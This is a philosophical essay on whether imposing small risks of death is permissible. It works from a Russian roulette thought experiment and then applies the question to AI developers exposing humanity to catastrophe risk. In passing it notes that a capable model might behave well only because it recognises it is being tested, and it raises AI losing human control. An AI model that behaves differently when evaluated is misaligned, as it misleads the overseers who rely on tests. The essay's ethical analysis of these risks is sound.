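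Someone who already accepts a limit of this form for killing therefore needs no new intuition about Nora. But the formula can't apply to every act that might kill someone, because a Sunday drive, which saves nobody, would then have to save a thousandth of a life to be permissible. Portmore's example covers only the risk of murder, so anyone who adopts it still has to explain why a tiny risk of murder should be treated differently from a tiny risk of killing someone in another way.

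### If nobody knows who the sixth person is

Suppose instead that the men will draw lots for the rooms and leave the last one to Nora. She has to decide before the draw whether to play. If she refuses, each sleeper has a five-in-six chance of getting one of the men, and so faces a risk of about 0.083 percent. If she agrees, each has a one-in-six chance of getting Nora, and the risk falls to about 0.017 percent. All six sleepers would want her to agree, and none has an ex ante complaint if she does.

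This apparently strong argument for playing does not depend on the risk being small. With every chamber of every revolver loaded, the men will kill five of the six sleepers if Nora refuses, and she will kill one if she agrees. Her agreeing lowers each sleeper's chance of being killed from 5/6 to 1/6, so all six would still want her to agree. Anyone who thinks the sleepers' shared interest justifies playing when each gun holds one bullet should apparently think the same when each gun is fully loaded.

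Some deontologists accept this. In a similar case that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes in *The best argument against deontology is about suitcases* (2026), three people are shut in suitcases, one above a trolley track and two on it. Nobody knows who is in which suitcase. Pushing the one at the top would save the two below and cut each person's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. In *People in Suitcases*, Kowalczyk calls the view that permits the push ex-ante deontology. It tries to combine the usual constraints on harming people with the idea that we should act in everyone's interest when we can.

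Kowalczyk argues that this view has serious problems when an agent must make several decisions over time. The guesthouse case can illustrate how one might arise. Suppose Nora has to load her revolver at noon and fire it at one o'clock, and at half past twelve she will learn that her room is Iris's. At noon it is in everyone's interest that she load the gun and carry out the plan. At one o'clock it is no longer in Iris's interest, so the constraint applies again and Nora must stop. If she foresees this, she has no reason to load the gun. All six sleepers would have wanted her not to learn the name, although learning it doesn't change what she would be doing to Iris.

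Kowalczyk concludes that we have to choose between commonsense deontology, which forbids the push even when it is in everyone's interest, and a more consequentialist morality, and recommends the latter. A deontologist could also say that it matters when the men draw the lots. If they already have, Iris is the sixth person even if nobody knows it, and Steuwer would say that Nora's playing raises Iris's objective risk from zero to 0.1 percent. Iris's complaint is then the same as if Nora knew her name. If the draw is still to come and is a matter of chance, nobody has that complaint yet. This reply would deal with sealed suitcases, whose contents are already fixed, but not with a fair draw between fully loaded revolvers.

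One might also object that promising to go along with such games will encourage people to set them up. A LessWrong commenter raises a similar worry about a version in which a mad scientist randomly assigns seven friends their roles. The commenter thinks the friends should clearly commit in advance to sacrificing one of them, but that outside the thought experiment, rewarding people who are willing to kill would have drawbacks. The men in the guesthouse might well try their game again if it worked on Nora. That is a good reason for a hotel to have a policy against giving in to them, but it would apply just as much if they were asking her for money.

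### Whether it matters that nobody faces a sure death

A deontologist might want to let Nora play with one bullet but not with a thousand, on the grounds that people's shared interest can justify imposing a risk of death but not killing. A thousand bullets fill the cylinder, so she is certain to kill one of the six. With one bullet, nobody is ever sure to be killed, and she will almost certainly kill nobody.

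But very few killings are certain beforehand. If Nora and the men each leave one chamber empty, nobody is certain to die, but each sleeper's risk falls only to about 17 percent, and Nora is still 99.9 percent likely to kill whoever is in her room. Even the man on the bridge might survive his fall. So the reply needs a line below certainty, and any such line faces the difficulties raised in the skiers case. It isn't clear why the line should fall at one particular number of bullets.

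The reply is also about Nora's act alone, whereas Kamm's argument is about what a permission would imply about everyone. If a thousand people in Nora's position all play, the probability that at least one of them kills someone is 63 percent. Each of them can truthfully say that she only took a small chance. But if morality permits them all to play and they do, then on average they will kill one person and the men will kill five fewer.

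A low risk weakens Iris's claim against being exposed to it, but it also weakens the case for overriding that claim, so the smallness of a risk is not enough to show that no constraint protects people from it. When Nora refuses, the expected number of deaths rises by 0.004, whereas four more people die when the woman on the bridge refuses to push. Bruns (2021) calls it the "value paradox" that, when a greater number of people face severe harm, it seems inappropriate to care about anything except reducing the harm. That worry is far less pressing in the guesthouse, where the greater number will almost certainly wake up unhurt.

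### Chases, burns and offsets

Police officers who chase a dangerous driver impose a risk on some people to reduce the risk to others. Suppose a drunk driver is heading for a street where he will expose each of five pedestrians to a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. An officer can cut him off only by speeding down a lane, where she will expose a cyclist to the same risk. If the officer is permitted to do this, it might seem that Nora is permitted to play.

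But the officer doesn't need the cyclist to be in danger, and the chase would go better if the lane were empty. The chase is more like steering a trolley onto a side track, which Kamm permits even when it will certainly kill someone. To match Nora's case, the officer would have to shove the cyclist into the road to make the driver brake, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the driver brakes too late. This seems much worse than the chase, although the odds are the same. If so, there may be a constraint against using people by endangering them, even at low odds, but none against endangering them as a side effect of protecting others.

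Real chases are harder to judge, because a driver may speed up when he sees a police car behind him. The officer then adds to the danger for the people she is trying to protect, and it may be unclear whether she lowers the overall risk.

Firefighters face a similar uncertainty when they light small fires to burn off fuel before the bushfire season. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar notes that many of Australia's fiercest bushfires began as such burns, when the weather changed unexpectedly. If the burn and the bushfire threaten the same houses, a careful burn can lower everyone's risk. If the burn endangers one farm that no bushfire would have reached, its owner faces a new risk for other people's sake, as Iris does. But the firefighters aren't using the owner. Nor does the burn minimise rights violations, since a bushfire doesn't violate anyone's rights.

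Philosophers have written more about offsetting, in which someone imposes a risk and also removes one. Barry and Cullity (2021) ask when someone who does both is acting permissibly overall. In their example, each boat trip on a river releases 100 units of a toxin, enough to cause one expected cancer death in the town downstream. A boater who also runs a machine that removes 100 units from the water adds nothing to the townspeople's risk, and Barry and Cullity think he may go boating.

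The machine probably still changes who gets cancer. In a later paper, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset*, they compare this with a lottery in which the person whose ball is drawn from a bag will suffer some harm. Shaking the bag before the draw probably changes who that is, but it makes nobody's prospects worse. But they doubt that a boater who pollutes one river and cleans up another can justify making some people's prospects worse by pointing out that he makes other people's better. Nora is in much the same position as this boater when she knows that she will be playing on Iris. When the rooms are assigned by lot, she does better than the person who shakes the bag, because she improves everyone's prospects.

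Barry and Cullity might still object to her playing because of another of their cases, which Berkey describes in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* (2024). A man pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a boat trip and then takes a trip of his own. The townspeople's risk is the same as if he had left Ned alone, but Barry and Cullity think he acts wrongly. They conclude that we should also compare what he does with neither man going boating, and by that comparison he adds one expected death.

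In the guesthouse case, this comparison starts from a night when neither Nora nor the men play, so everyone's risk is zero. By playing, Nora raises Iris's risk by 0.1 percentage points if she knows which room is Iris's, and everyone's by about 0.017 points if the rooms are assigned by lot. She therefore counts as imposing a risk on all six sleepers even when she makes each of them safer than they would actually have been. If that risk is excessive, she must not play. This is close to a constraint on risk that applies even when breaking it would be in everyone's interest.

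Berkey partly agrees with the judgement on the man who pays Ned, but explains it differently. On Berkey's account, the man takes advantage of the wrong Ned was going to do to get himself a boat trip that nobody could otherwise justify. Berkey accepts that other people's wrongful intentions can sometimes make it permissible to do what would otherwise be wrong, as when someone uses force to defend an attacker's victim, but in that case the justification comes from the victim's interests. Nora doesn't want to play and would be doing it for the five, so Berkey's explanation doesn't count against her.

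Berkey also describes a version in which the man could either run the machine or pay Ned, either of which would cost $100. Since he could permissibly go boating if he ran the machine, the people downstream seem to have a much weaker complaint if he pays Ned instead. Barry and Cullity would have to say that the complaint is no weaker.

A more basic difference is that the man does not need to go boating to stop Ned. Once he has paid, he could stay at home, and the town would face no risk from either of them. Nora, by contrast, stops the men by pulling the trigger. So even if the judgement that the man may not go boating is correct, it is poor evidence for a constraint against imposing a risk to prevent greater ones.

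### What a bystander should want

Suppose a porter looks in and sees Nora raise the gun to Iris's head. If constraints are agent-relative, Nora's aim should be that she herself does not play. That aim gives the porter no reason to stop her, and since her playing will spare five people, he may have reason to hope she goes ahead.

Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that deontologists need not accept this. The usual constraint requires each agent to ensure that *she* does not kill to prevent more killings by others. Dougherty proposes a rule that requires each agent to ensure that *no one* does so. This rule is agent-neutral because it gives everyone the same aim, but it still forbids the woman to push the man. Dougherty points out that any constraint can be rewritten this way. For risk, the rule would require everyone to ensure that no one exposes a person to danger to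 prevent more such exposures by others. The porter should then want Nora to refuse, and should stop her if he can, even though five men will then pull their triggers.

Dougherty finds it appealing that people would share a moral vision in this way. This shared vision also answers the charge that deontologists care only about keeping their own hands clean, since the porter's hands are clean whatever Nora does. Kieran Setiya takes a similar view. According to Chappell's *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017), Setiya holds that if you should not harm one person to benefit others, then in general you should not want anyone else to do it either.

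The shared vision is less appealing when the rooms are assigned by lot, because the porter would have to stop Nora from doing something that all six sleepers would want for their own sakes. Dougherty could avoid this by limiting the rule to exposures that are against somebody's interests, but the rule would then permit the draw between fully loaded revolvers.

A further problem arises when people cannot ensure that nobody breaks the rule. Suppose two other women in two other guesthouses are about to play, each to stop five men, and the porter can prevent them only by playing on someone himself. If the shared aim is to have as few preventive exposures as possible, he should play. But constraints were supposed to forbid this kind of trade. Hammerton (2017) argues in *Is agent-neutral deontology possible* that no theory can be both agent-neutral and deontological. Setiya presents his view as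 a form of consequentialism, and Cox and Hammerton (2021) reply in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints* that it fails to capture some features of constraints.

Chappell thinks deontologists should accept the agent-neutral reading, and that this reading shows what is wrong with constraints. In *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021), Chappell imagines a deontologist called Ard, who so badly wants the five on the track to live that he shouts at the woman on the bridge to push. When she tells him to do it himself, he says he mustn't, because it would be wrong. He admits it would be wrong for her too, but says this is no concern of his. Chappell thinks someone who took the constraint seriously would shout at her to stop.

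If that is right, bystanders should prefer five killings to one killing that prevents them. Chappell's main argument, in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), is that anyone with this preference cares too little about the five. Suppose each additional ordinary murder makes things one unit worse, so that six murders are one unit worse than five. Now suppose someone kills a person to prevent five murders, but the attempt fails and all six people die. This is no worse than six ordinary murders, since the killer at least meant well, so it is at most one unit worse than five murders. For the deontologist, a successful attempt is also worse than five murders. Success is therefore less than one unit better than failure, even though it saves five people's lives.

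In a passage Chappell quotes, Setiya defends the preference by arguing that if the only way to save someone from murder is to kill an innocent person, "the damage has been done" already, and killing the innocent person only makes things worse. Chappell replies that if the damage really has been done, saving the five unacceptably turns out to achieve little. In *Preference and Prevention* (2022), Chappell concludes that constraints are incompatible with taking violations of them seriously.

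The weakest step is the claim about bystanders. A reader of Chappell's blog described six men who each want to murder someone for fun, where the other five would happen to fail if the sixth succeeded. It seems that a bystander should prefer that only the sixth succeed, although his act is wrong and nobody should encourage him. Chappell agreed and called the case an interesting puzzle, because the sixth man's victim is not killed as a means of saving anyone. If bystanders can prefer the result of a murder without approving of the murder, perhaps Ard can prefer that the five live without shouting at anybody.

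Chappell's argument applies to the guesthouse with very little change, using a one-in-a-thousand exposure as the unit instead of a murder. A deontologist who thinks everyone should want Nora to refuse must then say that, once she has pulled the trigger on Iris, the difference between the men keeping their promise to spare the other five and breaking it matters less than one exposure. This is less shocking than indifference to five murders, because probably nobody will get hurt. The deontologist could avoid this conclusion by denying that five exposures are much worse than one, but it would then be hard to explain why Nora's exposing Iris is serious enough to forbid. Setiya's defence also looks weaker here, because it is strange to say that the damage has been done to five people who will almost certainly be fine even if nobody helps them.

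### Giving one's own killings more weight

Portmore keeps constraints agent-relative and explains them by what each agent should want. On this view, an act is permissible if the agent has no alternative whose prospect she ought to prefer. An act's prospect is the set of ways things could go if she performs it, with the probability of each. She should want fewer murders, but care more about not committing murder herself. Portmore rejects Dougherty's and Setiya's proposals partly because he thinks that, other things equal, each of us ought to prefer that someone else break a promise rather than that we break one ourselves.

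Because the view compares prospects, it applies to Nora without a separate theory of risk. Suppose she should count a murder of her own as heavily as a hundred murders by other people. If she plays, she takes a one-in-a-thousand chance of something that counts as a hundred, which is 0.1. She prevents five one-in-a-thousand chances of something that counts as one, which is 0.005. So she should refuse. She should also refuse if the revolvers are full, since filling them multiplies both figures by a thousand and leaves their ratio the same. On these assumptions, the constraint doesn't weaken as the odds fall. If every gun held one bullet, Nora could play only to stop more than a hundred men from playing.

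Portmore responds to the worry that Nora cares more about her record than about Iris. He argues that the ends an agent should have can depend on the status of the people she affects, and that Nora's most important end should be to treat people with respect and never as mere means. An agent treats someone as a mere means if she uses him without his consent when he could reasonably refuse. He can reasonably refuse if he has at least as much at stake as anyone who would benefit. For example, a man can reasonably refuse to suffer a severe headache to spare several others mild ones, but apparently not to save their lives.

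Iris would take on a 0.1 percent risk of death to spare each of the other five the same risk, so she can reasonably refuse. If the men had each loaded a hundred bullets, the other five would each face a 10 percent risk, and it would be much less clear that she could reasonably refuse a 0.1 percent risk to spare them. So on this view, the size of a risk matters only in comparison with the risks to other people.

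If the rooms are assigned by lot, each sleeper has more to gain than to lose from Nora's playing, so it seems none of them could reasonably refuse beforehand. She might then not be treating anyone as a mere means, even if every chamber were loaded. She would still have her weaker end of not committing murder, and would have to weigh it against the five murders she could prevent. But Portmore is mainly concerned with objective probabilities, so this would apply only while the outcome of the draw was still a matter of chance. Once the men had drawn their lots, Iris could refuse, even if neither she nor Nora knew that she was in the last room.

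## People exposed to a small chance of AI catastrophe

Companies that build advanced AI may be endangering everyone alive, and some of their own employees think so. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

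Estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe vary widely. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years at about one in ten, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who puts the chance of annihilation above 95 percent. Torres is sceptical of such forecasts. Participants in a forecasting tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent.

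For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave estimates over three rounds and could revise them after reading one another's anonymous reasons. On average, they estimated a 21.5 percent chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. They still put the chance above 10 percent if everyone took practical precautions. But "catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A financial crash that killed nobody could qualify, so 21.5 percent isn't an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

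### Why developers carry on

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI. He rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, though never zero. He gives three reasons for continuing to build AI: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever stopped believing this.

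He also thinks that AI is safer overall because Anthropic exists. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and they copy its practices when these attract recruits and customers. But he wants the industry to slow down, and Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published the same month, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They cite scientific discovery, new treatments and national security, and argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from earlier that November, describes the company's precautions, such as training models without internet access and being able to halt their output within 35 seconds, but it doesn't argue that other people should have to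 bear the remaining risk.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risk acceptable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so Lifland thinks a slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

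### A taxi and an opening bridge

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI developers to a taxi driver whose route crosses a bridge that has just begun to lift. The driver suggests jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

Developers don't intend a catastrophe, just as the driver doesn't intend a crash. The driver would die too, which suggests that he values his passengers' lives no less than his own, but this gives him no authority over theirs. The sleeper would have had the same complaint if the Russian roulette player had used a bomb that would kill them both. The passengers would also share the benefit, and developers likewise promise that everyone will benefit from AI. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* describes the company's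 mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

Unlike the taxi driver, who at least asks his passengers, AI developers have not asked most of the people they may be endangering. Häggström admits that the medical rule of informed consent is hard to apply here, since giving everyone a veto would end nearly all large projects, while without one, some people would bear risks they never accepted. He thinks developers need democratic consent instead, from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. An American election of this kind would be an improvement, but it would leave out most of the people at risk.

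The probability in the taxi case is also known, whereas nobody has a reliable figure for AI. Häggström argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that their tests can't show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a capable enough model might behave well only because it recognises the test. Other dangerous industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats them as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

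Finally, if an AI system killed everyone, nobody could make amends, because no one would be left to pay or receive compensation. A man whose toaster damages his neighbour's kitchen can at least pay for the damage.

### One percent for everyone at once

Suppose, for illustration, that building a certain AI system has a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people and will otherwise kill nobody. Compare this with a pollutant that gives each of the eight billion an independent 1 percent chance of dying. The pollutant would almost certainly kill 80 million people, give or take a few tens of thousands.

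| | Pollutant | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| Chance that nobody dies | practically zero | 99 percent |
| Expected deaths | 80 million | 80 million |
| Strongest complaint, judged by prospects (ex ante) | 1 percent of full strength | 1 percent of full strength |
| Strongest complaint, judged by how the worst-off person fares (ex post) | practically full strength | 1 percent of full strength |

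The last row follows Steuwer's version of the ex post view. On this view, the 99 percent chance that nobody dies makes the AI system about a hundred times easier to justify than the pollutant, even though each person is in equal danger from either. It would be strange to tell a woman that her complaint is weaker because everyone she knows would die with her.

The ex ante view treats a risk the same whether or not the deaths would happen together, but it ignores how many people face the risk. Francis's view also treats these cases alike, but it adds up people's claims, so eight billion claims against a 1 percent risk weigh as much as 80 million claims against certain death.

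Häggström is more cautious about such sums. He calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he won't base a prohibition on this figure alone, because decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply very small probabilities by enormous losses. That disagreement is much less of a worry at 1 percent, since people routinely pay to avoid smaller risks.

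A victim-focused constraint doesn't depend on whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. Torres distinguishes further-loss views, on which extinction is worse because it also prevents all future lives, from equivalence views, on which it is bad only because of how people die. The constraint concerns what developers owe to the people they endanger, and people who never exist can't complain of having been put in danger. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Torres quotes, similarly argues that on Scanlon's contractualism, a principle permitting extinction would be acceptable if it had no involuntary bad effects on people now alive. An AI catastrophe would have such effects.

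Developers are also unlikely to stop at one system, so small risks can add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction we would accept for the sake of continued AI development. His own is 2 percent, because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other threats. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

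Each release endangers the same people, so anyone alive can object to the whole series on her own behalf. Developers therefore can't dismiss the total risk as one that no particular person bears, which is how Aboodi and colleagues dismissed it in the case of the two skiers.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a deontologist can hardly oppose advanced AI without hypocrisy. Developing it only raises the chance that people will die, as do driving to work and talking to someone while carrying the flu. Decker says deontologists who accept these activities can't object to risk as such, and that they become consequentialists once they start arguing about how large the risk is.

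The first half of this is right. But a 1 percent risk of death is 10,000 times the risk that McCarthy imposes on Jones with a Sunday drive. McCarthy would have to drive past every Sunday for 192 years to match it, so someone can consistently object to the 1 percent risk and not to the drive.

A person can argue about probabilities without being a consequentialist. Consequentialists care about probabilities because they affect how much good an act can be expected to do, but deontologists can care about them for other reasons. Tenenbaum, for example, thinks that a low enough probability changes what a person is doing.

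Decker also says that extinction only changes the timing of deaths that were going to happen anyway, but the same is true of every murder. Decker's more interesting claim is that people would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, which Decker thinks only AI could plausibly provide. Perhaps many would, but developers haven't offered anyone that exchange, and the people who would refuse it face the risk along with those who would accept. Häggström reads opinion polls as showing that, in the West at least, a silent majority wants to slow AI development.

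### Gains and losses within one life

In Frick's example, giving a child the vaccine is permissible because the child who bears the risk also stands to benefit. AI developers could defend exposing people to a small chance of catastrophe in the same way, but that defense works only if those people also stand to benefit from AI.

A 1 percent risk of death reduces the life expectancy of a girl with 80 years left by nearly ten months, and that of an old man with five years left by about 18 days. If AI medicine can be expected to give each of them an extra six months, the gamble is good for him but bad for her. The separateness of persons means that his gain doesn't make up for her loss. She can reject any argument that humanity as a whole benefits, since no single person both bears her loss and receives his gain.

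But if we compare the two individually, he has more at stake than the girl. He expects to gain over five months on balance, while she expects to lose less than four. Separateness therefore seems to favour building the system, unless we add that endangering her is worse than failing to help him. Defenders of the constraint against killing needed a similar claim about the man on the bridge.

If the system turns out to be safe, the girl will live six months longer and will have lost nothing, so she has no complaint on the ex post view. On the ex ante view, the developers still owed her a justification when they acted, and their success doesn't provide one. Under this rationale, an unharmed person therefore has at most a complaint about her earlier prospects, and that complaint might be weak.

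### Everyone alive in July 1945

Everyone on Earth may already have been exposed to a risk that harmed nobody. Before the first nuclear test, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end all life. As Häggström recounts, three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, though their report called further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test, and we now know that the atmosphere couldn't have caught fire.

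The laws of physics ruled out the atmosphere burning, so the test posed no objective risk to anybody, and on Steuwer's view nobody had a complaint. Bowen's view gives the same result, because there was no close possibility in which the atmosphere burned. But the physicists who ran the test couldn't be sure that the disaster was impossible. As far as they could tell, they were taking a small chance with everyone's life, like someone playing Russian roulette with a gun he doesn't know is a stage prop.

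AI may be similar. The training method may determine from the start whether the system will kill everyone or never endanger anyone. The 1 percent would then measure only what developers don't know about their own method. On Steuwer's view, this ignorance doesn't weaken a complaint, so each of us has either a full complaint or none, and nobody can yet say which. This doesn't help a developer decide whether to go ahead. Oberdiek's standard, the evidence a reasonable person would use, is more useful here. By that standard, people can have a complaint about a risk that could never have harmed them.

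Whether people exposed to the risk have also been treated contrary to their status depends on how far inviolability extends. In the guesthouse case, the most defensible version of inviolability forbade using people by endangering them. AI developers don't do this, since they would be glad if their systems posed no danger. On this narrow version, an unharmed person's status is intact and the developers have not acted against it.

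A broader version starts from Quinn's thought that each person should have the main say over her own body and mind. Suppose the taxi passengers are asleep, the driver jumps the bridge without waking them, and the car lands safely. He made a decision about their lives that wasn't his to make, even though he didn't use them. The same seems true of a developer who imposes a 1 percent risk of death on people without asking. This version doesn't have to forbid driving or cooking, because someone can let others decide about ordinary small risks and still have the main say over her life. But it needs an account of when a risk is large enough to take that say away, and Quinn's idea doesn't provide one.

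Amodei's objection to dice may matter here too. On Smith's account of abnormal harm, building AI would be more like making toast than like playing Russian roulette if a catastrophe could happen only because someone had blundered. Häggström argues, however, that a highly capable AI may develop goals very different from ours unless its makers ensure otherwise, and that they don't yet know how to ensure it. If he is right, a catastrophe might need no special explanation. But even an abnormal harm can be too likely, and 1 percent is the chance Allie took when she demolished a building her colleagues had already checked.

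### What developers would be doing

On Nagel's account, the constraint against killing doesn't apply to AI developers because, like drivers, they don't aim at anyone's death. A person who is never harmed would therefore have no complaint based on the constraint.

Steuwer's account does better if we extend it to risks that nobody intends, as the drunk driver's case suggested. Each person then has a complaint against the developer for endangering her and a separate one against her government for failing to protect her, even before anything happens. On Tenenbaum's view, a developer that thinks there is a 1 percent chance of killing everyone can hardly call the risk trivial. So it is endangering people, which Tenenbaum would allow only for a very significant good.

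AI developers say they are pursuing benefits such as a cure for cancer. That is a much better reason to endanger someone than a slice of toast, so Tenenbaum's rule doesn't by itself settle whether developers may impose the risk. We would also need to know whether people could get the cure more safely, for example by waiting longer for it.

Agent-regret explained part of the appeal of these accounts. Williams's lorry driver, for example, has to live with having run over a child. But if an AI catastrophe killed everyone, no developer would be left to regret it, and if the catastrophe never happened, there would be nothing of this kind to regret. So the complaint of a person who bears the risk can't depend on how developers would feel afterwards.

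### Insurance and the right to life

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argues that even a strict libertarian can object to this risk, because people should pay for the harm they impose on others. AI developers, he says, should therefore have to buy insurance against catastrophe, with premiums that depend on how they behave. This would make reckless development too expensive.

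A reader objected that some leading libertarians wouldn't recognise the claim. Murray Rothbard held that people may use force against a threat only if it is "palpable, immediate, and direct", and he worried that acting on vague future threats would excuse tyranny. Walter Block has defended flying planes over people's houses, and thinks the risks of nuclear power are legitimate under libertarian law. Another libertarian writer counted pointing a pistol at someone as aggression even if nobody fires, but didn't count creating a risk of an accident. The reader counted all this against these theories, because creating a significant risk of killing everyone plainly seems to violate people's rights.

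The objection about the pistol is close to Nagel's distinction between aiming at a harm and merely risking it. But it would also excuse a drunk driver on an empty street, and few people who live on that street would accept that excuse.

Insurance would have to pay people in advance for bearing the risk, because nobody could pay out after everyone had died. At a million dollars per life, a 1 percent risk comes to $10,000 per person, or $80 trillion in all. No company could pay this, and Soares may intend that. But even if one could, paying people would not amount to getting their consent. If a man left $10,000 on a sleeping woman's bedside table, the money would not give him the right to play Russian roulette on her, even with a one in a hundred chance of killing her. Soares's proposal is more convincing as a way to discourage recklessness than as a way to make the risk fair to those who bear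 it.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the right to life in international human rights law gives states a duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against a threat of serious and irreversible harm. The principle began in areas like environmental law, and lawyers still dispute its exact content, but Druzin and colleagues think it has become a general principle of international law.

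If they are right, a person can have a claim to protection even if she hasn't been harmed and nobody knows how likely the harm is. This suits the case of AI, where the probability of catastrophe is disputed. But her claim is against her government, and it differs from a constraint because a state with a duty to protect life should presumably choose whichever policy makes a catastrophe least likely, even if that means letting one company take a smaller risk to prevent others from taking a larger one.

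### Building to prevent a larger risk from rivals

Suppose that if a careful AI company stays out of the race, its rivals will expose everyone to a 3 percent risk of death. If it builds first, the rivals will give up and the risk will be only 1 percent. Should a constraint against imposing risk stop the company from building?

In the guesthouse, Nora could lower the risk to five sleepers only by raising it for Iris. Nobody is in Iris's position here. Each of the eight billion people, including the girl with 80 years ahead of her, would be safer if the company built than if it didn't, so everyone has a reason to want it to build. The separateness of persons is no objection, because nobody loses so that others can gain. Neither is the narrow version of inviolability, because the company isn't endangering anyone as a means of stopping its rivals.

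Some agent-focused views would still forbid the company from replacing its rivals' 3 percent risk with its own 1 percent risk. For example, it should refuse if it should count deaths it causes a hundred times as heavily as deaths its rivals cause. But this refusal is much harder to defend than Nora's. Portmore could say that Nora refuses out of respect for Iris, whereas the company's refusal triples the danger to the people it is refusing to endanger.

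Barry and Cullity's test might also count against the company, which raises everyone's risk by a percentage point compared with a world where nobody builds anything. Berkey would ask whether the company is exploiting its rivals' wrongdoing to get something for itself. Anthropic earns money from its models, whereas Nora gains nothing by playing. Amodei says his company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, which is relevant to this charge. But a company that really makes everyone safer doesn't seem to wrong them just by making a profit.

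So none of the victim-focused rationales gives a strong reason to forbid building in this simplified case. Real companies are in a different position, because Nora knew that the men would keep their promise and that nothing else would stop them. Amodei has no such promise from Anthropic's rivals, who have carried on building. If the total risk without Anthropic is 3 percent and its own models add 1 percent, its presence lowers the total only if it cuts the risk from everyone else to below about 2 percent. Publishing safety techniques might do that. But Mowshowitz points out that when Anthropic races to build superintelligence, it also encourages others to race, which could increase the risk they add.

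Every company in the race can offer the same justification. According to Häggström, DeepMind set out to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, the founders of OpenAI didn't trust DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI didn't trust OpenAI. Each could say that the world was safer with it in the race, but they can't all be the most careful. If each overestimates how much it reduces the risk from the others, together they may create a much larger risk than any of them meant to prevent.

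Lifland instead wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks American companies should resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race ahead regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. This plan would permit a smaller risk to prevent a larger one, but only as a last resort, as in the guesthouse. Amodei thinks stopping is infeasible, so he would say that companies have already reached something like the point of last resort.

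The delay he announced does little to test this. Lifland's median estimate is that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. If governments managed to make every company stop, Anthropic could no longer justify going ahead by pointing to its rivals. It would have to justify the risk to the girl by the benefits AI would bring her, or explain why the benefits to other people were enough.
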